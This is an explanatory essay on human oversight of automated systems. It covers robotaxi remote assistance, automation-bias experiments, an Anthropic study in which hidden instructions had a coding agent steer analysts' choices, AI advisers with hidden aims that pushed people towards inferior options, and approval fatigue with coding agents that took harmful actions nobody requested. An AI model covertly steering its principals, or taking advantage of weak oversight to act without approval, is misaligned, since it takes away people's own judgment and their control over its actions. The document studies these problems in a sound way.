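| Waymo | The situation is ambiguous and more context may help, even if the car could proceed | Answer questions and suggest paths, which the car can reject |
| Aurora | Certain situations, such as an unusual road closure | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | The vehicle proposes something that may fall outside its pre-approved driving behaviour | Approve the proposal or suggest another |
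| Zoox | The car needs more input | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Tesla | The car or a rider requests help | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph |

May Mobility's vehicles need a person's approval for any behaviour outside a permitted list, even one the vehicle would probably carry out well. Waymo's trigger is closer to an uncertainty threshold, set cautiously enough that a car may send a request even when it could go ahead. According to Waymo's letter, the car keeps driving while it waits and resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A Waymo request is therefore closer to a request for advice than to a handover, and the person often plays no part in the decision.

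None of these companies uses remote staff for ordinary driving. That is sensible by Waymo's figures. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Having people make such a car's ordinary decisions would be like having them review the 8,000 easy cases.

Waymo has also published more about staffing than any other company. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some vehicles are always parked or charging, so there are fewer than 43 on the road per agent. Time per ride is a better measure of how little human work is involved. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo gives over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents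 spent all of that time on rides, they would average less than two minutes per ride.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request human help. Waymo argued that the figure would help competitors and is not material to understanding the system's performance. The second argument has some merit, because a low request rate may mean that a car is competent or that it fails to detect when it needs help. But that ambiguity is a reason to publish the rate alongside the errors made with and without human advice. Waymo told Markey that it measures its agents' correctness and handling time, so it presumably has estimates of both h and c.

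### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

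The car had been right to stop, and asking for help turned a correct decision into a wrong one.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites this incident as a reason for doubt. The assurance is probably sounder when the advice is a suggested path, because a car can check the path against what its sensors detect. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. It is much harder for a car to check the answer to a question it sent because its sensor data were inconclusive.

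Markey's office also wondered whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or was seeing a delayed picture. Neither explanation looks likely. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences, but this one was in Michigan, and Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its American centres at 150 milliseconds. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account.

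One person's answer may not be enough to act on when one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that waiting needlessly behind a school bus costs $1, and that passing one with active signals costs $10,000 on average, counting the small chance of hitting a child. The car should then pass only if the chance that the signals are active is below about one in 10,000. If the car's software puts that chance at 50%, and agents asked whether the signals are active are wrong 1% of the time, a "No" lowers the chance to 1%, which is still a hundred times too high. A second "No" from an agent who judged the scene independently would lower it to roughly one in 10,000. Under these invented figures, a single "Yes" is enough to keep the car waiting, but it needs at least two independent "No" answers before it passes.

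Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses before this. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December 2025, Waymo told the federal road-safety regulator about a software defect that let cars that had stopped for a school bus drive on while its signals were still active. The company said it had updated every affected car by mid-November. A year later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations.

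To establish the causes, the inquiry has to distinguish confident errors, in which the car sets off without requesting help, from wrong answers given by the agents. Training the agents will not prevent confident errors. If the agents' answers are wrong, a more cautious threshold will only send them more questions.

### When every car asks at once

A threshold that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cases become uncertain at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests spiked. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

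Queues of this kind grow quickly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 50 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. At 90 requests a minute, the queue stays short. At 150, it grows by 50 every minute, and after 20 minutes a new request has 1,000 others ahead of it and a ten-minute wait. The cost of a review, c, can therefore jump just when the system most needs reviews. A waiting car may also block a lane, so c includes other people's time.

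The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), prepared as background for a hearing, records 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by Waymo's cars. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

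Some robotaxis were also blocking others. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) pointed out in a comment that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. An agent could therefore answer every request correctly without clearing the jam.

Waymo responded by changing when its cars request confirmation. It said it had introduced the requests out of caution early on and was now "refining them to match our current scale". It was also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Knowing that the whole district has lost power could make a car less likely to misjudge a dark junction, which lowers p and, under the threshold rule, justifies fewer requests. A larger fleet only makes the requests harder to staff, which changes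 c. A later section covers what happens when c moves the threshold. Waymo did not publish error rates for dark junctions with and without confirmation, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change is due to better information.

California has since tightened its rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced licensing and training standards for remote staff and a 30-second limit for answering calls from emergency services. The limit does not apply to requests from the cars. Companies must also report when a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The reporting rule does not cover a car that stops, receives an answer from remote staff and drives on, even if the answer was wrong.

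## Automation bias: how reviewers treat a machine's recommendation

In Austin, a car acted on a person's wrong answer. Organisations that use people to check software have more reason to worry about reviewers accepting the software's wrong recommendations. When that happens, the review costs as much as any other but protects nobody, which is why the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name.

Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If software flags suspicious benefit claims, an officer makes an error of commission by rejecting an honest claim because it was flagged, even though payslips in the file explain the apparent problem. It is an error of omission if the officer pays a claim with an obviously altered payslip because the software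 did not flag it. Errors like this are harder to find afterwards because claimants do not appeal against mistakes in their favour.

### Bias, complacency and sensible reliance

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on two problems that people often confuse. Complacency is poor monitoring, in which someone with other work to do checks an automatic system too seldom and misses failures they would have noticed doing the job by hand. Automation bias affects what a person decides after the machine makes a recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, since attention plays a part in both, and that experts are prone to both. Practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

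Some people in these experiments looked at information that contradicted the machine's recommendation but followed the recommendation anyway, apparently without taking in what they saw. So a log can show that an officer opened the payslips, but not that the officer noticed anything odd about them.

Accepting advice because it is usually right is a different matter, and often sensible. Let p be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

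p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f,

so review improves accuracy only if pd is greater than (1 − p)f. Take a system that is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors. The reviewer removes three errors per 100 cases. If the reviewer also spoils 2% of the correct outputs, that adds 1.9 errors, and the final rate is 3.9%. At 4% spoiled, the final rate is 5.8%, which is worse than no review. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer can afford to spoil about six correct outputs in 1,000.

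The override rate, which is the share of outputs that a reviewer changes, is a weak measure of automation bias. The reviewer whose final error rate is 3.9% changes about 5% of outputs, but a reviewer who changed 5% at random would have a final error rate of 9.5%. Measuring automation bias requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so researchers usually plant the errors themselves.

### Experiments with planted errors

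The early experiments used flight simulators. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students with only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

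Professional pilots did little better in a related study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). The researchers gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning that no other instrument supported. All the pilots who got the warning shut down the engine. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

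Most of the evidence on experts has since come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They showed each image with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system, and had deliberately made 12 of these grades wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
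|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. Only five radiologists were very experienced. Nobody graded images without a suggestion, so some of each gap may come from right suggestions improving accuracy rather than wrong ones reducing it.

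Errors of omission also occur in diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a study in which readers became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer. Skill may make the problem worse. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammography readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. One plausible reason is that they could find cancers on their own that the software could not, so they had the most accuracy to lose.

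Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to resist than a number. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave both a model's advice on six written cases. Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73%. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about training.

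The largest of these experiments suggests that the design of the review form also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People let more errors through when they had to supply a correction for each one they flagged. Those with favourable attitudes towards AI also caught fewer errors than sceptics. Plenty of office software has the same design flaw, since users can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph of reasons to reject it.

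### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

All of these experiments need a right answer, because otherwise nobody could say that a reviewer had followed wrong advice. But organisations say they keep people involved largely for decisions that have no right answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that experts who hand work to an AI agent "still make the decisions that matter". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published that summary in October 2026 with a randomised trial that tested the assumption. In the trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what.

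The analysts worked for an imaginary farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for its members. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the programme to every farm or discontinue it. The board required a productivity increase of about 3% to 4% but had not said what it meant by productivity. Each analyst spent roughly an hour on the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

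On the way, the analyst had to make four choices that good statisticians could make either way. For each one, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, to falsify nothing, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a rather breathless report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results for each choice:

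| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the option their agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop per hectare, or crop per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes since enrolment, or current levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or the whole membership | 81% |

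On average, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because an agent with no influence would have matched the analyst half the time. A better measure of influence is how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, which is 72 percentage points (86 − 14). If no analyst deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent favoured, its preference determined about 72 choices in every 100. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and the coin happened to match that option in half of them.

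Many analysts probably had no view of their own when the agent made its recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent named its preferred option before the analyst had taken a side. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

But analysts often deferred to the agent even when they had already formed a view. In the 38 cases where an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its recommendation, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. 新智元 repeats an anecdote from Alex Tamkin about an analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan before opening the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued against the plan on two of the four choices, and the analyst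 accepted its recommendation in a single line.

### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

Coin flips also set which recommendation the agent favoured, but its influence here was less clear. When the agent favoured rolling the programme out, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. The study's main analysis puts the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). A gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the agent had no influence, which misses the usual 5% standard. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but the result (23 points, p = 0.110) is too uncertain to conclude much from.

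The analysts had little control over whether to recommend rolling out or discontinuing, because by then they had an estimate and the board's bar largely determined what to do with it. The estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

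Suppose the programme raises the crop per hectare by 5% and operating costs per hectare by 3%. Measured per hectare, productivity rises 5% and the programme passes. Measured per unit of cost, it rises 1.9% (1.05 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.019) and the programme fails. An agent that gets its preferred measure adopted can therefore determine whether the programme passes without commenting on the recommendation.

### Why deference matters when no answer is wrong

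One reply to the study is that it found nothing harmful, since both options were defensible, the agent told the truth, and the analysts accepted good arguments. On this view, making the choices by an open coin toss would have led to equally competent work.

Whether a farming cooperative should maximize crop per hectare or crop per unit of cost depends on what it wants. That is a contested value, of the kind that supposedly makes a case complex. The cooperative hired an analyst to think about that choice, or to notice that the board had not decided and ask. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) points out that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on judgment calls that its author barely considered. Checking the cooperative's analysis for errors will not help, because it contains none.

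Deference also makes second opinions less informative. People commission them because agreement between independent experts is evidence. If experts would split evenly on a choice, ten of them working separately would be unanimous about once in 500 times. If each instead chose the same agent's preferred option 86% of the time, they would be unanimous more than one time in five, and a client would mistake this for strong evidence. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says the researchers warned of this false consensus where many teams use one model.

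The coin flips prevented this in the experiment by giving different analysts agents with different preferences. Real agents are more uniform. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick.

### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident (71 out of 100) as those who had resisted at least once (73).

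These figures do not prove self-deception. Someone asked why they chose crop per hectare is being asked for a reason, not for who suggested it, and people can sincerely adopt a good argument they heard elsewhere. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. The difference matters little to anyone checking the work, because a written justification looks the same whether the reviewer thought of it, was convinced by it, or copied it.

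People are unreliable at reporting what influenced them, even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter recounts a study in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and the neighbourhood. The pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of a fire were similarly unreliable.

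An organisation cannot find out whether its reviewers judge independently by asking them whether the software is useful or how far they rely on it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people took advice on everyday financial and emotional decisions. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of people still called these advisers helpful.

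### How far the analyst study generalises

The researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent may argue less forcefully. The study used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. No human colleague played the agent's part, so the study cannot show how much of the effect is specific to machines, and a confident co-worker who always spoke first might have nearly the same effect.

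However, IT之家 reports that participants' research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the study can rule out only a fairly large difference.

The 50 analysts who used the agent made fewer decisions themselves, but only three of them made serious errors of method or coding, compared with six of the 11 who worked without AI. The group without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. 新智元 reports that these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and 11 is a very small number. Still, the results are what one would expect if the agent is good at code and arithmetic.

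### Reviewers who do catch errors

Some of the best evidence against strong automation bias comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software displayed some miscalculated scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the staff's decisions with the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff were experienced people doing their own jobs, and they had the caller's account and the family's history as well as the score, whereas the mammography readers had only an image and a suggestion.

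*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments, one of them with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, in which people saw the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm. This doesn't rule out excessive deference to algorithms, because people who deferred too much to both advisers would produce the same result. The civil servants also took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used on childcare benefits, when they were presumably most suspicious of algorithms.

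In other cases, advice from an imperfect system does more good than harm. In *A Large Language Model for Complex Cardiology Care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), general cardiologists assessed patients with suspected inherited heart disease, with or without a model's help. Specialists reviewing the assessments blind found clinically significant errors in about 13% of the assisted ones and 24% of the unassisted ones. Even if the cardiologists accepted some of the model's mistakes, they avoided more of their own. In a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from smaller or less rigorous studies, and says it needs confirming.

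Expertise probably protects people best when someone who knows the subject can recognise a bad answer. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, while the experts more often chose to finish less and scrutinise the agent's work. These results are compatible with the analyst study, because an expert can spot an invalid solution but has no such error to spot when both options are valid.

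### Reviewers who reject good advice

A reviewer can also give a machine's recommendation too little weight, as the radiologists in the previous section did with AI predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily than the algorithm's.

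Sánchez describes what may be a serious case of the same thing. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have ignored good advice or asked for it badly, but either way their diagnoses missed most of what the model could have contributed.

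Automation bias lowers d, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and distrust raises f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Urging reviewers to be more sceptical may raise both, so it could make decisions better or worse overall. The useful remedies help reviewers tell good advice from bad.

### Explanations

Explaining an AI's answer can make people more likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, found this effect in tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. An explanation should let a reviewer spot flaws in the AI's reasoning, but people in the study apparently took its presence as a reason for confidence.

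Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments with 731 people, they varied the difficulty of a maze-solving task and the effort needed to check the AI's answer against its explanation. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than doing the task. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, and to see little point in reading one that was as tiring to check as the original problem.

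A warning that points to the mismatched line on the payslip is therefore more useful to the officer reviewing benefit claims than a paragraph about the claim's overall risk profile. The officer can check the line in seconds but has nothing to compare the risk profile with.

Judgment calls are harder. The agent in the analyst study constantly gave honest explanations, but they rarely included reasons a competent person might choose the other option. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest case for each side. This would at least let reviewers know that there was a choice to make, but they would have more to read at every choice, and the study did not test the idea.

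### Accountability

Another approach is to make people answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to their flight task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) and told some students they would have to justify their performance. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

Telling the airline pilots that they were accountable made no difference, but those who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Professional pilots, like most doctors and officials, presumably know they are accountable before a researcher tells them.

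Whether reviewers follow the software also depends on what they are accountable for. Officers have to explain themselves if they override it and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the software if they follow it, so holding them responsible makes following it safer for them. Rewarding accuracy avoids this, but the organisation then has to find out which decisions were right. That takes time and money, and is impossible for choices like the cooperative's.

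### Judging before seeing the output

The remedy with the most direct experimental support is cognitive forcing, which means designing the work so that people must think before they can accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to improve meals by swapping ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, though none removed it. People disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy demanding thinking, which is a problem for a safeguard meant to work on everyone.

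*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied nineteen veterinary radiologists. When they had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's, they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The researchers were surprised to find that the extra step did not lengthen the work.

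If a remedy makes reviewers disagree with the system more in general, its value depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose that having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's recommendation raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, and the share of correct outputs spoiled from 1% to 3%. Where the system is wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate rises from about 4.0% to 4.9%. Where it is wrong 20% of the time, the final error rate falls from 12.8% to 10.4%. An organisation that escalates well mostly sends reviewers cases that the system often gets wrong, so judging first makes more sense for escalated cases than as a rule for every file.

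Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation may offer only limited protection, since participants in the analyst study abandoned 60% of their stated preferences when the agent disagreed. But the study had only 38 cases, and the analysts had volunteered their views, so a formal requirement to decide first might work better. It would also leave a record of the officer's first judgment beside the final one. The organisation could then count how often staff change their minds after seeing the recommendation, and check a sample of those cases to see whether the first judgment or the recommendation was right.

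## Repeated approval, fatigue and loss of skill

Most reviewers in those experiments judged fifty cases or fewer. A programmer who supervises an AI agent may face hundreds of decisions in one session, because many agents stop for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request, called an approval prompt, usually shows the command and lets the programmer allow or refuse it. Nearly all the commands are harmless. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests.

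### Why scrutiny falls with volume

People are bad at noticing things that rarely occur. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe and colleagues concluded in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search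 Tasks* (2007) that rarity makes people more willing to answer that nothing is there, but no worse at telling a target from its surroundings.

Reading a command differs from searching a picture, but a programmer has good reason to make a similar shift. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, finding a dangerous one takes more than five and a half hours on average.

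In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied clinicians who received automatic reminders while treating patients. The more reminders clinicians got, the less likely they were to accept one, particularly if it was a repeat. The researchers found no evidence that a heavy workload alone made a difference. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that scrutiny did vary with time pressure, as well as with trust in the agent and the possible consequences.

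An approval prompt also interrupts the programmer, who is often busy with something else. The agent waits for an answer, and allowing the command is the quickest way to get both working again. Refusing it usually means finding out what the agent was trying to do and explaining what it should do instead.

Even a careful reader would learn little from many approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. It attributes 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files.

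People who check an agent's work carefully do not necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review cannot make up for this, because a command can expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

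### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check called auto mode would replace most approval prompts in its programming agent, Claude Code. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes usage figures and an experiment.

Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The 97% approval rate alone is not enough to show that, because an attentive user would approve more than 97% of prompts if fewer than 3% of the commands were objectionable. The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they wanted.

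Many users had stopped some of the prompts from appearing by writing allow-rules, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules covered programs such as Python, which can do practically anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

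Each of these rules widens the routine category, and people who are tired of prompts have a strong incentive to write broad ones. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that automatically turned those approvals into rules could permanently apply choices that someone made while tired.

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement also gives the number of times the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in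 the rest:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People would have caught very little of what the software missed here. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers stopped six of them, or about 5%. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

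Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Those who clicked fastest may have got through the most prompts before the planted one appeared, so part of the fall may reflect carelessness rather than fatigue.

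Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, which fatigue cannot explain. They were not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own database was at risk would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was studying its own product. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

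Still, the gap is so wide that the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Even if people working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, far below 89%.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and judged whether the user had asked for them. The agent caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

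People had real work at stake in these sessions, but they had chosen which mode to use and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement does not include the share of all sessions flagged in each mode. If 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions were flagged, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (0.072% of all auto-mode sessions against 0.063% of all manual sessions).

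Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, except for users who had set a different default. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What experienced users do instead

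A user who stops approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

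Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents its customers had built on its models. Humans were involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of actions on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

These results may mean that people oversee agents less as they grow used to them, and least of all on difficult work. They may also mean that people oversee agents differently, by watching and stepping in instead of approving every step. Anthropic prefers the second interpretation and argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene. It therefore advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action. Such a requirement would also make Anthropic's product slower to use.

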